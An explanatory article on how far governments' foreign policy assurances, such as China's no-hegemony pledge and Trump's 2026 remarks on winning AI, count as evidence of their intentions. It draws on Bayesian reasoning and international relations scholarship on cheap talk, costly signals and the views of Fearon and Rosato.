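# Whether a government's stated foreign policy intentions can be trusted as evidence of how it would use a powerful technology

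## How a government's statement can count as evidence

Governments often announce how they will use a powerful technology. Several have made promises about nuclear weapons, and many now make similar statements about artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who has to predict what a government will do, such as a rival's intelligence service or a forecaster, must decide how much weight to give these statements. Scholars of international relations have debated this question for decades, mostly in relation to wars and weapons. The problem arises with all governments, elected or unelected.

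Chinese officials have said for half a century that China does not seek hegemony, meaning domination over other states. In *Never Seek Hegemony* (2022), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs traced the pledge to a speech that Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, gave at the United Nations in April 1974. The ministry added that President Xi Jinping renewed it in 2017, whatever stage of development China might reach. China's State Council Information Office wrote in an official policy paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), that the country "will never seek hegemony or expansion". Chen reported in *Beijing's message for Asean* (2026) that Sun Haiyan, a senior Communist Party official, took the same message to Southeast Asian states in July 2026.

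On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Nine days later, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

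Before asking whether a government's statement is sincere, a forecaster has to settle what it is about and what kinds of government would have made it. Readers skip this step if they treat the Chinese statement as reassuring and the American one as a warning. Readers who distrust Beijing also skip it if they dismiss the Chinese statement as a lie and excuse the American one as bluster.

### What the words are about

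A regime's intentions are what it plans to do, and its capabilities are what it is able to do. China's State Council Information Office emphasizes intentions. Its paper describes openness about intentions and policies as the transparency that matters most in practice, and gives as the prime example China's pledge not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The paper contains much less about capabilities. When it came out, US intelligence was alleging that China had put intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new missile bases, according to *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, in the specialist magazine Arms Control Today. The pledge and the silos do not contradict each other, since a state that plans only to retaliate may still want an arsenal large enough to survive a first strike. But a larger arsenal also makes other plans feasible, so any judgment that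 China would not strike first has to rely more on the pledge. Trump's remark also mixes capability and intention. He claimed that America leads, which is about capability, and said he wants to keep the lead, which is an intention. He did not say what the winner would do to the losers.

The value of a statement as evidence also depends on when the intention is supposed to hold. In May 1978, in remarks to a trade delegation from Madagascar published as *Realize the Four Modernizations and Never Seek Hegemony* (Deng, 1978), Deng conceded that China's pledge not to seek hegemony was easy to understand while the country was poor, and that the question was how it would behave once it had developed. He told his guests that they were younger than he was and would be able to see for themselves. He said that China would not practise hegemony if it remained socialist, and that if it gave orders to the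 world it would have ceased to be socialist. This comes close to making the promise true by definition, because it establishes only that Deng would not have called a domineering China socialist and leaves open how likely China was to become domineering. Six years later, in *We Must Safeguard World Peace and Ensure Domestic Development* (Deng, 1984), he dropped the condition and promised that China would side with the Third World even when it had become "prosperous and powerful". He may have been sincere, but he was describing how people who had not yet taken office would use means that he had never had.

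What a state does can also differ from what its leader says. On the day of Trump's remark in Ireland, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, a member of his own party, called for "some guardrails" on AI, and a White House economic adviser said he expected officials to meet that week to discuss next steps. American AI policy results from this kind of disagreement and negotiation, and voters can replace most of the people involved within a few years. The gap between words and actions is probably narrower in China. The State Council Information Office describes nuclear command as highly centralised under the Central Military Commission. This suggests that the leadership's word is better evidence of what the state will do, as long as the leadership holds to it, but also that fewer people need to change their minds for the policy to change. Sometimes a leader's exact words are uncertain. Stan,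 in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026), found no official transcript of the General Assembly speech on the day and noticed that news outlets had transcribed parts of it differently.

### Who the words are for

An assurance is a statement that a regime will not do something harmful to others, and a threat is a statement that it will. In the same UN speech, Trump also warned that he could annihilate Iran if it did not make peace, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump at UN* (2026). Both kinds of statement work only if the listener believes them, but leaders are tempted to exaggerate their readiness to fight when they make threats and their readiness to hold back when they give assurances. A forecaster should therefore discount the two in opposite directions. Leaders often combine them. At a summit with Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen in November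 2026, Xi said that the three countries should be "partners and friends" and also that none of them should challenge the others' red lines, according to *Xi makes four points on how major countries should get along* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The friendship he described is conditional, and a forecaster can learn most from where the red lines are.

A doctrine is a standing statement of when and how a government would use a weapon. One example is China's no-first-use policy, which the State Council Information Office says applies "at any time and under any circumstances". Doctrines are meant for foreigners, but they also guide a country's own armed forces. If officers plan around a doctrine, it should affect how they train, store warheads and set alert levels. Outsiders can look for these effects, which a bare assurance need not have.

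Statements for a domestic audience serve other purposes, such as winning votes or getting officials to work toward the same goals. Trump was speaking to American reporters in an election year when AI had become a major issue. Xi was addressing foreigners when he opened the World AI Conference in July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he argued against putting one country's security above that of others. A leader speaking to a domestic audience has less reason to reassure foreign governments, but may still want to flatter or mislead voters and party members.

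### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In words: take the probability you gave a hypothesis beforehand, ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false, and move towards whichever made the evidence more likely, in proportion to the difference. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

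odds after the statement = odds before × (probability of the statement if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the statement if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the statement is as evidence. If the ratio is 1, the statement does not change the forecast.

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks it 60% likely that a regime's aims are limited and 40% likely that they are expansive, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. The regime then says it does not want to dominate anyone. Regimes with limited aims nearly always say this, with a probability of, say, 0.95. Expansive regimes nearly always say it too, with a probability of, say, 0.90, because alarmed neighbours would cause them trouble. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so the statement raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.58 and the probability of limited aims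 from 60% to about 61%.

Now suppose that the regime lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A limited regime might do this half the time, since inspections are intrusive and some secrets are innocent. An expansive regime, with something to hide, might do it one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds that the regime is limited rise from 1.5 to 7.5, and the probability rises from 60% to about 88%. Among a thousand such regimes, 600 limited and 400 expansive, 570 of the limited ones and 360 of the expansive ones would give the assurance, so it rules out few of the expansive ones. Inspectors would be admitted by 300 of the limited regimes and only 40 of the expansive ones.

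| What the regime does | Probability if aims are limited | Probability if aims are expansive | Likelihood ratio | Forecast that aims are limited (from 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the assurance | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 61% |
| Withholds the assurance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Accepts inspections | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 88% |
| Refuses inspections | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 45% |

As the second row shows, when nearly every government gives an assurance, failing to give it is much stronger evidence than giving it. By the same logic, we would learn more if China dropped its no-hegemony line or its no-first-use pledge than if it repeated them another fifty times. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.06 each would raise the forecast to about 72%, but ten repetitions of a statement would raise it much less. Once a regime has said something at the United Nations, its officials will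 keep saying it whatever its aims, because stopping would cause alarm.

A statement can therefore be true and still be almost worthless as evidence. Suppose the regime in the example does have limited aims and its leader means the assurance sincerely. The forecaster should still move only from 60% to 61%, because a leader with broader aims would have said the same thing. Many arguments about whether a regime "can be trusted" confuse the leader's honesty with the strength of the statement as evidence. A forecaster can give an assurance little weight without accusing the leader of lying. Believing that the leader is honest is also no reason to give the assurance much weight if that belief was already part of the 60%.

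The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. By the end of 2024, according to the State Council Information Office, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. That is decent evidence about chemical weapons but weak evidence about wider ambitions, since an expansive regime that didn't plan to use chemical weapons could admit the inspectors at little risk, and refusing them would have breached the treaty. The strength of Trump's words as evidence also varies with the hypothesis. For whether the United States would use a lead in AI to coerce other countries, the ratio is not far from 1, because a president who planned to do so might well boast about winning, and so might one who only wanted growth, votes and safety from China. The speech at the United Nations is strong evidence that the United States won't join a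 global system of AI controls within the next year, because a president about to sign up would be unlikely to denounce the idea there.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In formal models of this reasoning, the regime's type is the hidden characteristic that the observer wants to learn. In the example the types are limited and expansive; elsewhere they may be restrained and aggressive, or resolute and bluffing. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make, binds no one and cannot be checked directly. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, explain why it carries no weight between adversaries in most bargaining models: when two states want opposite things, every type gains by making the same claim, so the claim does not help to tell them apart. It carries more weight in the models where interests overlap, because a speaker who wants to coordinate has little reason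 to deceive. Tingley and Walter also describe a rival camp, the constructivists, who think that the models miss part of what speech does, since argument can change what leaders want.

A costly signal is a statement or act from which a regime with bad intentions would lose more than one with good intentions. The difference matters because even a large loss is no evidence of intentions if both types would accept it. Inspections qualify in the example because the limited regime would lose some privacy, while the expansive one might lose its whole programme. Public pledges are harder to classify. Breaking a promise repeated since 1974 would presumably do some harm to China's reputation, so the no-hegemony pledge is not pure cheap talk. Much of the scholarly disagreement is about how great that harm would be and whether it would matter to a regime that had decided to dominate its neighbours.

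### Why AI raises the stakes

Transformative AI means AI that could change economic and military power at least as much as an industrial revolution. Some writers think that a state which developed it well before its rivals could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all of them and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, stress that nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Among other things, the state would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Even so, the prospect makes assurances harder to judge. A regime that made a promise among equals may see it very differently once nobody can punish a breach, and Patell and Guest add that the regime's aims may also change as dominance comes within reach. Misjudging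 an assurance would also do more harm. Rivals who trusted too easily might face a regime they could no longer resist, while those who trusted too little might start a preventive war over an advantage that was never going to materialise, or against a regime that would not have abused it.

There are five main views on how much a government's statements should count as evidence of its intentions. Sceptics hold that assurances reveal almost nothing, because restrained and aggressive governments both gain by giving them. Signalling theorists answer that statements are informative when a government would suffer for lying. A third group infers a government's aims from a close reading of its official texts. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), for example, draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to argue that China's aims are limited. A fourth group thinks that a government's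 record and incentives predict its conduct better than anything its leaders announce. Advocates of verification would rather replace trust with checks that work whether or not a promise was sincere.

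## The view that assurances reveal almost nothing

The sceptics' case rests on incentives, and its clearest statement concerns threats and war rather than promises. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly for both sides. Suppose two states dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. Rational states should find such a deal unless something prevents it.

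One obstacle is that each government has private information about its own army and its willingness to fight. If both feel sure of winning, and so each values war at $80, no division of $100 will satisfy them both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because governments could tell each other what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 didn't simply ask Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that telling the truth would often hurt the government that told it. A government can gain by exaggerating its readiness to fight if it wants a better deal, or by hiding that readiness if it fears looking like the aggressor. Other governments know this, so they discount what it tells them.

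Fearon proved the point formally. State A is deciding how much disputed territory to seize from state B and does not know how much B would suffer in a war. Before A moves, B may announce anything without penalty. Suppose that A would seize less after a tough announcement. Then every B, strong or weak, would make the toughest announcement available, and A would have no reason to seize less after hearing it. So A seizes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Fearon notes that the result can change if the two states meet often enough in similar situations for B to build a reputation. He proved it only for cases in which A does not choose at random how much to seize, and he allows that talk might shift A's beliefs slightly, though not enough to change what A does.

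His main example is the crisis of July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On July 18 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering" from St. Petersburg. Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin paid little attention, since Russia had reason to say this even if it planned to stand aside. Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with a British proposal for a mediation conference. He avoided asking London directly what it would do, because asking would have made Germany look like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, saw no need for a stronger warning until July 29, when backing down had become harder for everyone.

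The example supports Fearon's account of the incentives, but it also shows that disbelief can be dangerous. The Russian warning was true, and although German leaders had a defensible reason to discount it, doing so helped bring about a war they might otherwise have avoided.

### Why an aggressive government copies a free assurance

With assurances, governments are instead tempted to seem harmless. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives payoffs for a model by Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states. In the model, two governments each choose whether to hold back or arm. A restrained government would rather both held back, while an aggressive one would rather arm while the other holds back. Suppose one government can give an assurance before they choose, and the assurance doesn't itself change the payoffs. The table shows what that government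 gets.

| What the government giving the assurance does | If the observer holds back | If the observer arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained type holds back | 2 | −1 |
| Restrained type arms | 1 | 0 |
| Aggressive type holds back | 1 | −1 |
| Aggressive type arms | 2 | 0 |

The middle figure is higher than the one on the right in every row, so both types want the observer to hold back, whatever they plan to do themselves.

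For simplicity, suppose everyone knows the observer is restrained, and the observer thinks it 40% likely that the other government is restrained too. If restrained governments hold back and aggressive ones arm, the observer gets an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 by holding back and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 by arming, so it arms. If only restrained governments gave an assurance, the observer would believe it and hold back. But an aggressive government would then get 0 by keeping quiet, because the observer would arm, and 2 by giving the assurance and arming anyway, so it would give the assurance too. When both types give it, the observer's estimate stays at 40% and it arms. A restrained government that foresees this also arms, and two restrained governments get 0 each when they could have had 2.

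In signalling models, this is a change from a separating outcome to a pooling one. An observer who started at 60% would have held back anyway, because holding back yields 0.8 and arming yields 0.6, so the assurance would have made no difference in that case either. The invented figures for the assurance in the earlier Bayesian example rest on the same reasoning.

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a similar result in a model of two countries that can talk before they act. In many but not all situations, talking did not enable them to cooperate.

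Some aggressive governments will not bother to copy the assurances of peaceful ones. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that in models of reassurance the greediest states reveal their aims, or even exaggerate them, because they would rather press their demands now than wait. An assurance therefore helps to rule out an impatient aggressor but does much less to rule out a patient one, which is the greater concern when forecasting the use of a technology that may take decades to mature.

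Yoder also gives reasons why governments should find it harder to reassure each other than to threaten each other. As a rising state grows, its threats to fight become more believable because fighting becomes more attractive, while its promises of restraint become less believable because weakness may be what restrains it now. Acts that would prove good intentions, such as cutting an army, also expose an honest government to attack, so honest governments often avoid them. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which aim explains an act. In the 1930s Nazi Germany attributed its aggression to the wish to reunite ethnic Germans, which would have been a limited aim if it had been the real one. Yoder sees the same ambiguity in China's conduct in the South China Sea, which could be about national identity and natural resources or about control of sea trade and the regional military balance. The United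 States would care far more about the second pair. But Yoder concludes only that reassurance is harder than threatening, and explicitly rejects the view that it is impossible.

### Rosato's intentions pessimism

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, comes close to saying that a foreign observer cannot know a state's intentions. He distrusts a state's words and almost everything else the observer might use as evidence. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. He developed the argument into a theory, "intentions pessimism", in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021).

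He starts from the claim that intentions exist only in the heads of a few decision-makers, who have every reason to hide them. This applies to democracies too, in his view, since even in Washington only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. Outsiders must therefore rely on indirect evidence. In a policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), Rosato went through the main kinds and rejected each of them:

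- **Goals.** Historians with full access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Even a state that wants only security may decide to get it by destroying its rivals.
- **Ideology.** States with similar beliefs have fought each other. Rosato's chief example is the First World War, in which he counts Germany as a liberal power fighting four others. He also thinks that nationalism usually outweighs any shared creed.
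- **Democracy.** Elected leaders can use their authority and their privileged information to bring the public round to war.
- **Arms policy.** Great powers rarely make deep cuts, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive.
- **Institutions.** Powerful members can break the rules, and have often done so.
- **Past acts.** These are informative only if the leader, the leader's goals, domestic politics and the international situation have all stayed the same.

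The items on Rosato's list vary in strength. Many scholars would not call the Kaiser's Germany liberal, and if it wasn't, the example loses most of its value. Rosato also says that organizations like the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force nor allowed penalties for rule-breakers. That is too strong, because UN members undertake in the Charter to refrain from force, and the Security Council can impose sanctions, although its five permanent members can veto any aimed at themselves. His point about arms policy partly counts against his own view. If great powers seldom disarm because it is dangerous, then a government that does disarm has done something most aggressive governments would avoid. His argument about past acts is stronger, especially when a new technology has changed the international situation.

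He thinks that all these difficulties are minor beside the problem of future intentions. Even if an observer knew exactly what a government planned today, new leaders might take over, or the same ones might change their minds after a crisis, a realignment or a technological change. In Fearon's account of 1914, Russia's policy could have changed even without a new leader. Russia was growing stronger, and Austria feared that it would push harder in the Balkans. Russian leaders might sincerely have wished to promise that they would not. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, and so Russia would have been drawn into one, whatever it had wanted at the start. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise fails because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it, even if they mean it now.

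In *Sebastian Rosato on the US-China 'Collision Course'*, Zhang (2017) asked Rosato about a specific assurance, President Xi Jinping's proposal for a "new model of great power relations" without conflict or confrontation. Rosato replied that it did little to reassure the United States, because China might want only to cooperate, or it might want to grow unopposed until it could push America and its allies around. He applied the same reasoning to Washington, and called the situation tragic because both governments might have benign intentions and still be unable to convince each other.

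### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906

Rosato tested the theory on cases his opponents regard as their best. One is the "great rapprochement" between Britain and the United States. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration in a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain gave way, and in 1901 it accepted that the United States alone would build and control a canal across Central America. Over the next five years it withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region. The two countries have not come close to war since. Scholars who think states can learn each other's intentions believe the two governments came to trust each other.

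According to Irfan's (2023) summary, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato argues that Britain stopped competing with the distant United States because it faced more dangerous rivals nearer home and lacked the money and ships to be strong everywhere at once. It remained acutely uncertain about what the Americans intended.

This is a good warning against assuming that every quiet border reflects trust. But Rosato has to show more than British uncertainty. A government that must leave one rival unwatched has to choose which, and it would be odd to choose without any estimate of what each rival was likely to do. Distance alone might explain the decision, though, and the case doesn't settle the matter. Yoder adds a detail that suggests how hard the estimate was. The United States quarrelled with Britain mainly over issues in the Western Hemisphere, which mattered far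 more to Americans than to the British. Once the United States had got its way on those, the two countries' remaining aims were largely compatible. American hostility in the 1890s would have been a poor guide to American policy twenty years later, which supports Rosato on past acts, although the rising power proved friendlier than its record suggested.

Rosato also examined Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era, France and Germany in the 1920s, Japan and the United States in the same decade, and the end of the Cold War. Irfan, who admires the book, doubts the Cold War case. Rosato explains that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to, and Irfan asks whether a state in that condition was still a great power of the kind the theory describes.

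### How often leaders lie to each other

John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago reaches similar conclusions in his theory of offensive realism. Defense.info's *Realism in an Age of Uncertainty* lists its five premises: great powers have no authority above them, can hurt one another with their weapons, cannot be certain of one another's future intentions, care most about survival, and act rationally. Mearsheimer infers that a great power is safest when it is much stronger than its rivals, and that it should seek power whatever they promise.

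In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), Mearsheimer found rather few cases of leaders lying to other governments, although his outlook might suggest that governments deceive each other constantly. He thought leaders lied more readily to their own publics. He defined lying narrowly, as an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker knows or suspects to be false, and treated spin and concealment as separate and more common forms of deception. He thought lies between governments were rare because rivals seldom take each other's word on security, so a lie gains little, and because constant lying would make words useless to everyone.

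This partly undermines the sceptics' argument. In the two-type game, the aggressive government lies every time because lying carries no penalty and might work. Suppose instead that only 30% of aggressive governments would lie directly about their aims, while 95% of restrained ones would give the assurance. The likelihood ratio would be about 3.2, and the assurance would raise a 60% forecast of restraint to 83%.

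There are two reasons not to use a figure like that. First, if lies are rare because nobody would believe them, they should become more common as soon as observers start believing assurances. Second, an aggressive government can often avoid lying by being vague. A leader who says that the country does not seek "hegemony" has said nothing about a particular island or what counts as hegemony. Mearsheimer's finding is a reason to give more weight to specific statements than to general declarations of goodwill, because a government would have to lie outright in a specific statement but can interpret a general one later.

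### Does uncertainty mean that observers learn nothing?

In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Charles Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to Rosato's article, and Rosato answered them in the same exchange. Glaser and Kydd study how states signal. Haas had argued elsewhere that leaders feel less threatened by states with ideologies like their own, and Owen that liberal states tend to trust one another. Rosato's objections to both arguments are the ones in his list. Glaser and Kydd had a more basic objection, that a rational government cannot ignore evidence just because it is incomplete. Yoder and Haynes, who set out this objection from Glaser and Kydd's earlier work, conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states, though it might still describe how real leaders behave.

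Rosato returned to the optimists' arguments in *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his book, and rejected them all, including the argument that many weak clues might add up to a strong one. He maintains that scholars have greatly exaggerated the chance of getting reliable information, and that great powers can almost never trust each other.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Rosato shows, often convincingly, that a given statement or act is *consistent* with both good and bad intentions. But it is worthless as evidence only if it is *equally likely* under both, which doesn't follow. In the earlier Bayesian example, accepting inspections was consistent with expansive aims and still raised the forecast to 88%. When Rosato told Zhang that Xi's proposal "could equally be interpreted" as a ploy, his argument depended on the word "equally". That word is probably close to right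 for a general assurance that a rising power gives up nothing by making, for the reasons in the two-type game. For arms cuts or intrusive inspections, the claim of equal likelihood needs evidence beyond the mere possibility of deception.

Five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to raise a probability from 60% to 92%. But the clues may not be independent. A government that has decided to appear peaceful will arrange its speeches, treaties and visible deployments to match, so an observer who counts them separately counts one decision several times. This problem is serious, and it is worst for clues that the government controls and can produce easily.

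Yoder and Haynes also tested whether people learn from each other's behaviour. They had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round version of the game for money at Purdue University. Players knew their own type but knew only the odds that their partner was benign, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. After the first round, they guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second round, benign players accounted for fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the first-round stakes were double those in the second, they accounted for nearly 85%. If half of all players were benign, those shares correspond to likelihood ratios of just under 1.5 and a little over 5. Players trusted a cooperative partner more when cooperating had been risky.

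The players still did not learn enough to remove the problem. When the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where reassurance should have worked best. Kydd had argued that initial mistrust need not prevent reassurance, but in the laboratory it clearly made reassurance harder. The experiment counts against Rosato's claim about actions, but it does not weaken the sceptical case about words alone, because the players could not talk to each other.

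Pessimism about assurances is most persuasive as advice for decisions where a mistake would be ruinous. In the two-type game, the observer loses 1 if an aggressive government exploits its trust, and it should hold back whenever it thinks the other government is more than 50% likely to be restrained. If the loss is 99 instead, to represent conquest, the threshold rises to 99%. An observer who started at 60% would then need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 66 before holding back, and hardly any statement or single act by a government is that strong. A defence minister facing those stakes who could only arm or hold back would arm at either 61% or 88%. Real ministers can also decide how much to arm and how fast, and the difference between 61% and 88% matters for those decisions. It matters even more to a forecaster, who has to give the probability itself.

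## The view that words inform when lying has a price

In the two-type game, an assurance is uninformative because restrained and aggressive governments want the same response from the observer. If they want somewhat different responses, even a statement that carries no penalty for lying can be informative. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more but has interests of its own.

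In an example with invented numbers, a government plans to build between 0 and 100 missiles. Its neighbour thinks every number equally likely and wants one interceptor for each missile. The government would prefer the neighbour to have 10 fewer interceptors than that, so that some missiles would get through but the neighbour wouldn't feel exposed enough to attack first. If the neighbour believed exact figures, a government planning 60 missiles would announce 50. The neighbour would learn to add 10, the government would then announce 40, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

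A vaguer statement can still inform the neighbour. Suppose the government says only whether its planned number of missiles is "below" or "above" 70. The neighbour then buys interceptors to match the middle of the stated range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A government planning 60 missiles wants the neighbour to have 50 interceptors. Since 35 is closer to 50 than 85 is, it truthfully says "below". A government planning 80 wants the neighbour to have 70, so it truthfully says "above", and no government planning a different number gains by lying either.

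If the government wanted only 2 interceptors fewer than the neighbour did, it could truthfully report which of five bands its plan fell into, but if it wanted 25 fewer, no statement would be informative. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that the speaker reveals only which band the truth lies in, and that under certain assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' preferences get closer. Another outcome is always possible, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful.

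In this example, the reassuring statement, "below 70", is also the less precise one. It covers more than twice the range of "above 70" because the neighbour has to allow for governments that understate their plans. Interests also vary with the subject. Two nuclear powers both want to avoid an accidental war, so what they tell each other about preventing unauthorised launches deserves more weight than what they say about their ambitions.

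### Reputation and the danger of provoking a rival

Even rivals may have reasons to be honest with each other. One reason, according to *The Might of the Pen* (Sartori 2002), is that governments expect to deal with each other again. Governments care more about some disputes than others, and one that admits when it cares little gives others reason to believe it when it says it will fight. If they catch it bluffing, it loses that credibility for a while and gets less of what it wants. In Sartori's model, the risk of this loss is enough to make diplomacy work even without voters who punish bluffing, and military strength is not the only way to become credible.

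How well the threat of lost credibility deters lying depends on how much a government would gain from a bluff and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose that being believed is worth 1 unit a year to a government, that it values each year's benefit at nine tenths of the previous year's, and that others ignore its word for the five years after they catch it bluffing. It then loses about 3.7 units if caught. It will bluff only for a gain larger than that if others are certain to find out, but for anything above about 1.8 units if the chance is even.

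Reputation is a weak check on assurances about a powerful technology. A government may gain enormously from deceiving a rival, and a breach may not come to light for decades. By then, a dominant government might not need anyone to believe it. Reputation should do more to keep governments honest about smaller and more frequent matters, such as the timing of military exercises. The historical evidence also supports words alone less than the model does. According to Tingley and Walter, Sartori later studied militarised disputes from 1816 to 1993 and found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the speaker had already built credibility through the costly use of force.

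Another reason for honesty is that hostile words can provoke the listener. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) starts from an exchange in the autumn of 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The reply was private, so no voters were watching, and too vague to put much of Germany's reputation at stake. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. One Russian diplomat recorded that his government dropped the idea of war because of Bismarck's warning.

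Trager's explanation is that the message put Germany's relationship with Russia at risk. Besides giving in or refusing, a threatened government can find new allies, build up its forces or strike first. A government that cares little about the issue will not want to risk provoking these responses, so a threat suggests that the government making it does care. Trager compares this to a job interview for two posts, one as a pilot and one as a flight steward. An applicant who has never flown a plane has good reason not to claim to be a pilot, even though that job pays more.

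This mechanism makes hostile statements informative, but it does little for friendly ones. An assurance encourages the listener to relax, and an aggressive government wants that at least as much as a restrained one. The mechanism also requires a good relationship that a threat could damage. Germany and Russia were on good terms in 1876, so even a mild warning was informative. A threat against a country that already expects the worst, such as Trump's warning to Iran, does less damage to the relationship and is therefore weaker evidence.

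A government's silence isn't reassuring either. In Trager's model, a government determined to fight sometimes says nothing, because a warning would give its rival time to prepare. In some of these cases, the rival would have given way if warned, and there would have been no war.

### A laboratory test of free threats

Tingley and Walter tested whether people respond to threats that cost nothing. Undergraduates played a game for money in which a "defender" faced eight "entrants" in turn. Each entrant chose whether to challenge the defender, who, if challenged, fought or backed down. One third of defenders were strong and earned more by fighting, while the rest were weak and earned more by backing down. Entrants did not know which type they faced, but could see how the defender had treated earlier challengers.

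The subjects played the whole sequence five times without communicating, and then defenders could tell each entrant privately whether they would fight. Nobody else saw the message, and the defender met each entrant only once per sequence, so breaking a threat could not damage the defender's reputation. In theory the messages should have made no difference, because weak defenders would send the same threat as strong ones.

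Threats made a large difference at the start. Without messages, 83% of the first entrants challenged the defender, compared with 38% after a threat. In the second round, entrants always challenged a previously unchallenged defender when there were no messages, but only 52% did so after a threat. The effect then faded. By the later rounds, when entrants could judge defenders by their past actions, they were slightly more likely to challenge a defender who had threatened them. Threats still had a small effect after a defender had backed down, with 85% of entrants challenging, compared with 95% when there were no messages.

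Weak defenders also fought more often in the first round if they had threatened to. Among defenders who had already backed down once, 17% fought after the rules changed, compared with less than 3% before. Tingley and Walter suggest that some people dislike lying or being inconsistent, or that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game.

Every subject played without messages first, so practice may explain part of the change. Leaders also have advisers and much more at stake than undergraduates do. But the results count against the strict view that messages between opponents never matter when lying carries no penalty. Such messages matter most when the listener knows almost nothing else about the speaker. This is seldom true of Washington and Beijing, which have decades of experience with each other even if a technology is new.

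### Tying hands and sinking costs

A government that wants to be believed can make its statements costly, and *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways of doing so. The government can sink costs by spending money now, for example on moving troops, that it won't get back whatever it does later. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word.

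Suppose a government claims an island and wants a rival to believe it would fight for the island. A determined government values the island at 60, and a bluffing one values it at 20. If the government first spends 25 on moving troops and the rival gives way at once, the determined government gains 35 and the bluffer loses 5, so a bluffer would not spend the money. Suppose instead that the leader makes a public promise and will suffer a penalty of 25 for backing down. The determined government expects never to suffer it. If the rival stands firm half the time, the bluffer can expect to gain 10 and lose 12.5, so the bluff isn't worthwhile. It would be worthwhile if the penalty were 15.

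Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. A leader who has made it very damaging to back down may have to fight when giving way would have been better. In the model's stable outcomes, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal. Real governments do sometimes bluff, which Fearon described as a puzzle the model leaves open.

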